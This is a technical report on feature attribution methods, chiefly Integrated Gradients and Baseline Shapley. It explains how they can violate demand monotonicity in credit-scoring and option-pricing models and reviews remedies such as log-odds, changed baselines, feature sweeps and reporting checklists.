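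Demand monotonicity requires the answer to the third question to be at least zero when the model is monotone, but it does not require the attribution to change by as much as the output. BShap's attribution for the first person rises by 1.5 minutes, from 22.5 to 24, while the job takes 3 minutes longer. Someone who used BShap to estimate the effect would get the right direction but only half the amount.

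No method's attributions can always answer the first two questions at once. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that completeness is incompatible with a local version of Dummy, which requires a feature to receive zero attribution if the output does not depend on it anywhere near the input. Take a model with one relevant feature, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 as that feature passes zero. If the baseline is below zero and the input is far above zero, the model is flat around the input, so local Dummy requires zero attribution for every feature, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

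This is the saturation problem again. A single number cannot represent both a feature's share of the total change and its lack of effect at the input.

In finance, people often ask the second question directly. Traders use the derivatives of a pricing formula, called Greeks, to measure how an asset's price responds to small changes in the formula's inputs. Chen and Gao note that banks set limits on the Greeks. These limits apply to current sensitivity, which IG's attributions do not measure.

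People affected by a decision may also care more about the second question. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* argues that a good explanation of an adverse decision consists of counterfactuals, which describe how the decision would differ if the facts were different. It rejects feature importance scores as unnecessary for this purpose. A lender's legal duty to report the principal reasons for a denial is closer to the first question.

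A falling attribution is not an error if the reader wants a share of the total change and accepts the baseline and the path. It becomes a fault when a lender or an investor presents that share as a measure of the harm from a further increase in the feature. BShap prevents the most misleading result, where the attribution changes in the wrong direction, but its attributions don't measure the effect of a further increase either.

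### Attributions that cannot predict the model's behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, raise a broader doubt about whether someone can tell from attributions alone how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature would increase or decrease the output. They conclude that, for the worst-case model, attributions from any complete and linear method may be no better than random guessing. Such methods include IG and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on the Shapley value.

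The simplest case has one relevant feature. Suppose three models predict a 10% risk of default with no missed payments and a 40% risk with four:

| Model | Risk at 0 | Risk at 4 | Risk at 5 | Attribution at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 10% | 40% | 47.5% | 30 points |
| Levels off after two payments | 10% | 40% | 40% | 30 points |
| Peaks at three payments, then falls | 10% | 40% | 30% | 30 points |

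Any method that satisfies completeness and Dummy must attribute 30 percentage points to missed payments in all three models. The attribution does not measure the effect of the fifth missed payment, which could raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged.

A similar construction works with many features. We can add to any model a function of feature i alone that is zero near the input but equals −c at the baseline. This doesn't change the model's behavior near the input, but by linearity, completeness and Dummy, it raises the attribution for feature i by c and leaves the others the same. By repeating this for each feature, we can give two models identical attributions even if they behave in opposite ways near the input.

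This construction also shows why the theorem needs assumptions about the baseline and the models. The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so that the model can be changed at the baseline without changing it near the input. The class of possible models must also include the altered ones. Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models do not, because their slope is the same everywhere.

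The result concerns tests in which a user looks at the attributions and decides whether the model has some behaviour, such as an output that rises with the feature. A test's sensitivity is its lowest chance of detecting the behaviour across all models that have it, and its specificity is its lowest chance of ruling the behaviour out across all models that don't. If two models have the same attributions but only one has the behaviour, a test that returns "yes" with probability p for those attributions has a sensitivity of at most p and a specificity of at most 1 − p, so the two add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

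Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to recourse (telling someone which way to change a feature to get a better outcome) and to finding spurious features (those a model relies on but should not). They also tested attribution methods on eight datasets, plotting how often a test detects a behaviour against how often it raises a false alarm. IG and SHAP often performed close to random guessing. These experiments matter because the theorem concerns the worst case and does not show how often attributions mislead people in practice.

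"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" recommends defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly. To find out whether one more missed payment would raise a borrower's predicted risk, a lender can change that feature and run the model again. This takes one extra evaluation, far less computation than IG needs. More complicated questions, such as how the model behaves throughout a neighbourhood around the borrower's data, need more evaluations.

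This theorem has two consequences for the dispute over demand monotonicity. First, BShap is also complete and linear, so switching from IG to BShap does not avoid the problem. Second, knowing that a model is monotone helps in a way the attributions do not. It rules out the third model in the table, so the lender knows that a fifth missed payment cannot lower the risk. The attribution of 30 points still does not distinguish the model that rises steadily from the one that has levelled off.

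Attributions can also mislead people who want to learn about the world, not just the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods, including IG, give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose a medical sensor measures a signal plus background noise, and a second sensor measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. IG gives the second sensor a nonzero attribution whenever its reading differs from the baseline, although you can't learn anything about the patient from that reading alone.

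That attribution correctly describes the model, which uses the second sensor. Dummy requires a zero attribution only for features the model ignores, not for features unrelated to the outcome. A doctor who took the attribution as evidence of a link to the disease would be mistaken, but none of the axioms discussed so far would prevent this.

### Are the axioms too restrictive?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau criticise the axioms themselves, calling completeness and Dummy "overly restrictive". They argue that, together with linearity, these axioms force every method to give results similar to multiplying the gradient by the feature's change. They use a Taylor expansion to write a smooth model near any chosen point as a linear function plus a remainder. The axioms determine the attributions for the linear part, so methods can differ only in how they divide the remainder.

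To limit the remainder, they scale all n features to lie between 0 and 1. Let M be the model's largest curvature, measured by its second derivatives, and let L limit how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change. The attributions for the remainder then have a total size of at most

L × n × M / 2

If the model is linear, M is zero and every method agrees, but if it is strongly curved, the bound can be too large to be useful. For the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, multiplying the gradient by the change gives 1 to each feature, while IG and BShap give 1/2. The remainder's attribution is therefore −1/2 for each feature, as large in magnitude as the final one. The axioms thus restrict attributions tightly for nearly linear models but allow a wide range of them for the models that people most need explained.

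The bound also does not cover IG, because no finite L exists for it. Adding the ripple 0.01 × sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.01. But at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it adds 100 to IG's attribution for x₁ and subtracts 100 from the one for x₂, because IG uses the ripple's steep slope. BShap uses only outputs, so its attributions change by at most 0.02. The general conclusion still holds for IG, but for a different reason. In a model with little curvature, the average gradient along the line must be close to the gradient at the input.

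Low curvature also limits violations of demand monotonicity. With features scaled in this way, IG's attribution for a feature above its baseline can fall as the feature increases only if the average gradient for that feature is below M/2. This cannot happen in a nearly linear model with a clear upward slope.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose keeping only linearity. They first choose attributions for models that equal 1 inside a rectangular region and 0 outside it, then build other models as sums of these. In their introductory example with two features between 0 and 1, the attribution for x₁ is the model's average output over all values of x₂, with x₁ held at its input value.

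This method satisfies demand monotonicity, since raising x₁ in a monotone model cannot lower any of the outputs in the average. But it gives x₁ an attribution of 1/2 in the model f = x₂, which ignores x₁. Other choices for the simple models would give different methods, so anyone using the framework still has to decide which properties matter when choosing the simple models.

### Whether completeness is worth having

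Some interpretability researchers would give up completeness instead. In the online dispute over completeness, the sceptic also saw no reason to care about the model's derivative at the baseline. The defender asked whether the sceptic would also reject Shapley values in ordinary games between players, but was open to counterarguments.

The discussion also compared IG with ablation, which resets one feature to its baseline and measures how much the output drops:

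Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline)

Ablation satisfies linearity, Dummy and demand monotonicity. When feature i rises, the output with feature i at its baseline stays the same, so the score rises by exactly as much as the actual output. In the painting example, the first person's score goes from 45 to 48 minutes when the job takes 3 minutes longer. Neither the IG score nor the BShap score rises by 3 minutes.

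However, the scores no longer add up to the total. The second person's score is also 45 minutes, because a painter who needs no time finishes immediately. The two scores therefore sum to 90 minutes for a 45-minute job. This matters to an insurer who needs to break a premium into parts, but it may not matter to someone who wants to know what each feature contributes given all the others.

Scores can also add up to too little. In the capped model, a borrower with two longer delays and three shorter ones has a risk of 0.3. Removing either group leaves the risk at 0.3, because the other group is enough to reach the cap. Ablation therefore gives both groups a score of zero, and a lender who relied on it would have no reasons to report for a denial that late payments caused. IG attributes about 0.17 to the longer delays and 0.13 to the shorter ones. Completeness ensures that at least one feature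 gets a nonzero score whenever the output changes, but the scores may still not answer the reader's question.

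## Where has the failure appeared in trained models, and what can a user do?

The failures of demand monotonicity described so far come from hand-written formulas. They prove that IG can violate the axiom, but not that it does so on networks trained on real data. Chen and Gao found a violation in one such network, which prices stock options.

### A put option from 2008

Chen and Gao used the 2008 option prices mentioned earlier, which consist of 123,969 records from 253 trading days. Each record has five features: the stock price (here, the level of an index), the interest rate, the time until the option expires, the strike price at which the holder may buy or sell, and the volatility. They trained one ReLU network for call options and another for put options, each with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. The root-mean-square pricing errors were 3.73 for calls and 3.85 for puts.

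They then took one put option and varied only its stock price:

| Feature | Baseline | Explained input |
|---|---|---|
| Stock price | 1250 | 1220 to 1320 |
| Interest rate | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| Years to expiry | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Strike price | 1240 | 1300 |
| Volatility | 0.25 | 0.40 |

A put should lose value as the stock price rises, so the axiom applies in reverse, and the stock price's attribution should never rise with the price. BShap's attribution met this requirement over the whole range, but IG's did not. Chen and Gao blame IG's failure on the option's large Gamma. Gamma measures how quickly the option's sensitivity to the stock price changes, and it is greatest when the stock price is close to the strike price.

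Gamma alone does not explain the failure. The Black-Scholes formula, the standard textbook model of option prices, also has a large Gamma near the strike price, but it satisfies demand monotonicity for these inputs. Its IG attribution for the stock price falls steadily, from about +15 at 1220 to 0 at 1250, −21 at 1300 and −29 at 1320. At 1320, the average gradient lowers the attribution by 0.41 for each further point on the index, while the curvature raises it by only 0.06. The network's slope or curvature must differ substantially from the formula's somewhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input. This is plausible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its slope changes only where two linear pieces meet. A trained network can therefore produce the failure where the theory it approximates would not.

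The network may not be monotone. Chen and Gao describe no constraint forcing its output to fall as the stock price rises. If the output rises anywhere in the relevant range, the axiom does not apply, and IG's attribution may reflect a defect in the network.

One sweep also can't show how often the failure occurs. Chen and Gao chose this put to illustrate the failure, and their other sweeps, from 1300 to 1500, showed the patterns that finance theory predicts. To estimate the frequency, someone would have to repeat the sweep on a random sample of options and record how often and how far the attribution moves the wrong way.

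### Other comparisons on trained models

In an earlier simulation study, *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo generated 10,000 artificial tabular records from each of two formulas. They trained ReLU networks on the records and computed IG and BShap attributions for 100 random inputs.

The first formula was additive, so the two methods would agree exactly on the formula itself. They differed slightly on the network because it had learned the formula imperfectly. The second formula contained interactions, such as the larger of two features. The methods differed more on the network trained on this formula, but not much more than on the formula itself. The study called the differences "not excessively big" and recommended BShap mainly because it also works for tree models.

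These simulations suggest that the disagreement is small in simple tabular models, but they do not test demand monotonicity. The researchers compared two methods on the same input and never raised a feature to see how its attribution changed. Two methods can give similar numbers for every input even if raising a feature wrongly lowers its attribution under one of them.

IG and BShap can disagree far more on images. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, estimated BShap for 40 small pictures of clothing by sampling 10,000 feature orders for each. They then measured the relative error of other attributions against these estimates. IG's error was above 1.1, which is worse than the error of 1 from assigning zero to every pixel.

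Chen and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of borrowers and explained its prediction for someone with two payments at least 90 days late, two 60 to 89 days late and five 30 to 59 days late. They then changed one of the five to be more than 60 days late. IG and BShap both raised the attribution for 60-day delays and lowered the one for 30-day delays, as one would expect. But under both methods, the total attribution for all late payments fell.

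Two features changed at once, so this does not violate demand monotonicity, but the borrower would still see less total blame for late payments after a payment became later. That total did not fall under the Owen value, a version of BShap that uses only orders in which the late-payment features switch consecutively.

### A list of reasons for refusing a loan

Suppose a lender uses a risk score that equals the painting function times 100, plus fixed amounts for three other features. Here x₁ is the number of missed payments and x₂ is the applicant's card balance, measured in units of some typical balance. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 90. An applicant with one unit of card debt has first one missed payment, then nine:

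| Feature | IG, one missed payment | IG, nine missed payments | BShap, nine missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 25 | 9 | 45 |
| Card balance | 25 | 81 | 45 |
| Recent credit applications | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Short credit history | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Number of open loans | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total score | 97 | 137 | 137 |

If the lender follows the US commentary and reports only the four largest IG attributions, the list includes missed payments when there is one missed payment but not when there are nine.

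IG's ranking is of some use to this applicant, who has nine missed payments on record. Halving the card balance would lower the score by 43 points, while having one fewer missed payment would lower it by about 1. But having no missed payments at all would lower it by 90, and the letter would not mention missed payments.

### Explanations of the same person over time

If the applicant receives a letter each time, they will probably compare the two. The points for missed payments fell from 25 to 9, even though the applicant has missed eight more payments. The card balance is the same, but its points rose from 25 to 81. The applicant might reasonably suspect an error in the lender's records, or conclude that missing payments does little harm.

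Training in statistics may not prevent such mistakes. Schut and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often misinterpreted the attribution maps they used.

### Risk limits

A third problem arises if a bank sets a limit on an attribution. For the earlier bond, which pays $10,000 in 30 years, an alarm might sound when IG attributes a loss of more than $2,700 to the interest rate. At a rate of 6%, IG attributes a loss of $2,984 to the rate, and the alarm sounds. When the rate rises to 12%, IG attributes $2,429 to it and the alarm stops, although the bond has lost another $1,380 in value.

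With BShap, the alarm would keep sounding because the attributed loss grows from $4,174 to $4,863. But BShap would not measure how much more the bank could lose. A rise from 6% to 7% costs the bondholder about $428, while a rise from 12% to 13% costs only about $71. Attributing past losses can therefore supplement, but not replace, the limits banks set on the Greeks.

### Explaining log-odds

The first remedy is to explain a classifier's log-odds instead of its probability. In the earlier logistic example, this removed the failure because the log-odds were a sum of the features.

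*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) gives a more general argument for this choice. The step that turns log-odds into probabilities is the same for every input, so it contains nothing the model has learned. But it flattens the output near 0 and 1, and it makes the classes' outputs depend on one another, because their probabilities must add up to 1.

In logistic regression, IG ranks the features in the same order on the probability and log-odds scales, so a lender that needs only a ranked list loses nothing by switching to log-odds. The sizes of the attributions are harder to interpret, because a large increase in log-odds can correspond to a small increase in probability. When missed payments rose from 10 to 15 in the logistic example, their attribution on the log-odds scale rose by 5, but the probability of default rose by less than 0.7 percentage points.

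Switching to log-odds does not fix the problem when the log-odds contain interactions. If the risk score in the table above were a neural network's log-odds, the attribution for missed payments would still fall from 25 to 9.

### Changing the baseline

A lender that wants to know the effect of missed payments alone can copy the applicant's other values into the baseline and set only missed payments to zero. Only that feature then differs from the baseline, so by completeness it receives the whole change in output. In the example, the attribution would be 50 points for one missed payment and 90 for nine. If the model is monotone, this attribution cannot fall as the feature rises.

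The lender can do this calculation without IG by running the model twice and subtracting. Repeating it for every feature gives the ablation scores described earlier, which need not add up to the total. Here they sum to 227 when the total is 137, because missed payments and the card balance each get the full 90 points that they produce together.

Chen suggests using the same person's previous record as the baseline. If missed payments have gone from one to nine since then and nothing else has changed, integrated gradients attributes the full 40-point increase to missed payments. If other features have changed too, average individual monotonicity still ensures that, in a monotone model, additional missed payments never get a negative attribution. This baseline is good for explaining what has happened since the last review.

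It is a poor way to explain the whole score, because the sum of the attributions over several reviews depends on the order of events. Suppose two borrowers both start with no missed payments and no card debt, and both end with nine missed payments and one unit of debt. The last row of the table shows the result of a single comparison with the starting point:

| History | Missed payments | Card balance |
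|---|---|---|
| One missed payment and the debt arrive together, then eight more missed payments | 65 | 25 |
| Nine missed payments, then the debt | 0 | 90 |
| Single comparison, start to end | 9 | 81 |

The two borrowers end up with identical records and scores, but the lender would give them very different explanations of how they reached those scores.

Hentschel argues that the choice of baseline should depend on the question being asked. To explain why a prediction differs from a neutral one, such as the average outcome, Hentschel takes many real inputs for which the model predicts roughly that neutral value, uses each as a baseline, and averages the resulting IG attributions. This avoids picking a single artificial baseline. Averaging does not restore demand monotonicity, because if a feature's attribution falls for every baseline, its average falls too.

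### Changing the method or the model

If a model has few features, BShap is the simplest way to guarantee demand monotonicity. The public credit dataset that Chen and colleagues used has ten features, so an exact explanation takes 1,024 runs of the model. As noted earlier, some of these runs may use combinations of values that never occur in the data. When several features describe the same thing, as with late payments of different lengths, a group version such as the Owen value also keeps the group's total from falling.

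For images, even approximate BShap is slow. Schut and colleagues timed one random order of features at almost 12 minutes on ResNet50, a common image classifier, and at 101 minutes on a larger vision transformer. Their proposed compromise, Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, switches the features in random batches and applies IG within each batch. It is equivalent to BShap when each batch contains one feature and to IG when a single batch contains them all. With eight batches, one random order took about 0.2 seconds on ResNet50.

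Schut and colleagues prove that the method satisfies eight axioms for every batch size:

- implementation invariance
- completeness
- both sensitivity axioms
- linearity
- symmetry
- non-decreasing positivity
- affine scale invariance

Demand monotonicity is not one of the eight axioms, and the method violates it when batches contain two or more features. Consider min(x₁, x₂) in a model with many other features that have no effect, with a zero baseline and x₂ = 1. With eight equal batches, x₁ and x₂ share a batch about one time in eight, and x₁ then gets its IG attribution. When x₁ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, its average attribution falls from about 0.56 to 0.44. Under IG, it would fall from 0.99 to 0.

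The method beat IG in a deletion test on ResNet50, scoring 0.014 against 0.060, where lower is better. The test replaces pixels with baseline values, starting with the highest attributions, and measures how quickly the model's confidence drops. The result depends on using the same baseline for the attribution and the test. When Schut and colleagues computed attributions with a black baseline but replaced pixels with white, IG did better, scoring 0.080 against the method's 0.183.

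Developers can also change the model. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) describes networks for credit scoring that treat each feature separately, add up the results and respect monotonicity. On the log-odds scale, such a model has no interactions, so IG and BShap agree and neither can violate demand monotonicity. However, the model is less flexible. Chen and Ye showed that an additive model usually cannot both have diminishing effects and always treat a longer delay as more serious than a shorter one.

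### Newer paths

Many researchers have tried to improve IG by replacing its straight-line path with another, usually to make image attributions less noisy. Schut and colleagues reviewed several of these variants and reported that nobody has proved any of them satisfies a new axiom. Two other methods come with axiomatic claims.

*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) builds the path backwards, starting from the input being explained and changing it step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of a reference example from another class. The endpoint becomes the baseline. Zhuo and Ge argue that the method satisfies completeness, Dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but they do not mention demand monotonicity. Their version of implementation invariance is weaker than the original because it applies only to networks with the same internal representations as well as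 the same outputs.

Demand monotonicity is hard to apply to IG² because the axiom holds the baseline fixed while one feature increases, but in IG² a change to the explained input can also move the baseline. Nothing in IG² prevents the path from doubling back, either. Lundstrom and colleagues showed with a counterexample that, on such a path, a feature can get a negative attribution even though the model's output never decreases when any feature increases.

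In one table, Zhuo and Ge report "monotonicity" scores of 0.486 for IG², 0.440 for IG and 0.458 for random attributions. These scores come from a benchmark metric that shares the axiom's name, and they aren't evidence about the axiom.

The other method began with a problem much like the one in this report. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points. Far from the boundary between the clusters, the output was nearly constant, yet IG's attributions varied widely from point to point. They varied because each input has its own line from the baseline, and each line meets the steep region near the boundary differently. Violations of demand monotonicity have the same cause, but this result is not one of them because the network is not required to be monotone.

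Their solution, geodesic IG, measures the length of a path by how much the output moves up and down along it, and then integrates along the shortest path. They say that it keeps all of IG's axioms and adds a new one, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the attributions to add up to the absolute change in output:

Σᵢ |Aᵢ| = |f(x) − f(x')|

Salek and Enguehard state a theorem that the absolute values of a path's attributions add up to the absolute change in output exactly when the path is the shortest one. The linear model 2x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), every path gives attributions of 2 and −1. Their absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by 1. No path can make these totals equal when features push the output in opposite directions, as missed payments and savings do.

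IG can satisfy the new axiom and still violate demand monotonicity. In the painting example, IG attributes 0.25 to each input at (1, 1), and 0.09 to x₁ and 0.81 to x₂ at (9, 1). None of these attributions is negative, so their absolute values add up to the output at both points. The output also rises all the way along the straight line to each point, so both lines are shortest paths by Salek and Enguehard's measure. Yet the attribution for x₁ falls from 0.25 to 0.09 as x₁ rises from 1 to 9.

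| Method | Properties its authors claim | Demand monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley | Eight axioms shared by IG and BShap | Not claimed; holds with one feature per batch, fails with larger batches |
| IG² | Completeness, Dummy, a weaker implementation invariance, symmetry | Not claimed; baseline can move with the input |
| Geodesic IG | IG's axioms, no-cancellation completeness | Not claimed; does not follow from the new axiom |

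### Sweeping a feature

A user who keeps using IG can check for the failure as Chen and Gao did, by varying one feature over the range that occurs in the data while holding the baseline and the other features fixed. At each value, the user records the output, the feature's attribution and the total attribution of all the other features, then plots the three curves together.

A user can check the output first. If it falls anywhere as the feature rises, the model is not monotone, and that may be a bigger problem than the explanation. If the model is monotone, any stretch where the attribution falls while the output rises or stays level violates demand monotonicity. The third curve shows how much credit the other features gained.

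Numerical error in the integral can look like a small fall in attribution, so a user should check at every point of the sweep that the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. The swept values should also be close together, because an attribution can drop suddenly when the line crosses from one side of a crease to the other. A sweep of 50 values with 200 integration steps each takes 10,000 gradient evaluations, a modest amount of computation for a credit model.

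To estimate how often the failure occurs, a lender could repeat the sweep for a few hundred randomly chosen applicants and report, for each feature, the share of applicants affected and the size of the falls in attribution. If the falls are rare and small, a note to users may be enough. If missed payments regularly drop off the list of reasons as they accumulate, the lender should change the method, the baseline or the model.

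### What to report

Readers cannot judge any of this unless they know how the attributions were made. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. For IG, the most important items are the output being explained (such as a probability or log-odds), how the features are grouped, the baseline, the path and number of steps, the axioms the method satisfies and violates, and the known failures that could affect the application. They also warn against reading an attribution as the effect of raising a feature by one unit, a mistake they say has appeared in published work.

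A user filling in the checklist's item on axioms can easily leave out the ones the method violates. Sarpong and Commey's example report, on IG for an image classifier, lists six axioms that IG satisfies and none that it violates. A lender that uses IG should add that the attribution for missed payments can fall when the applicant misses another payment, even if the predicted risk goes up.
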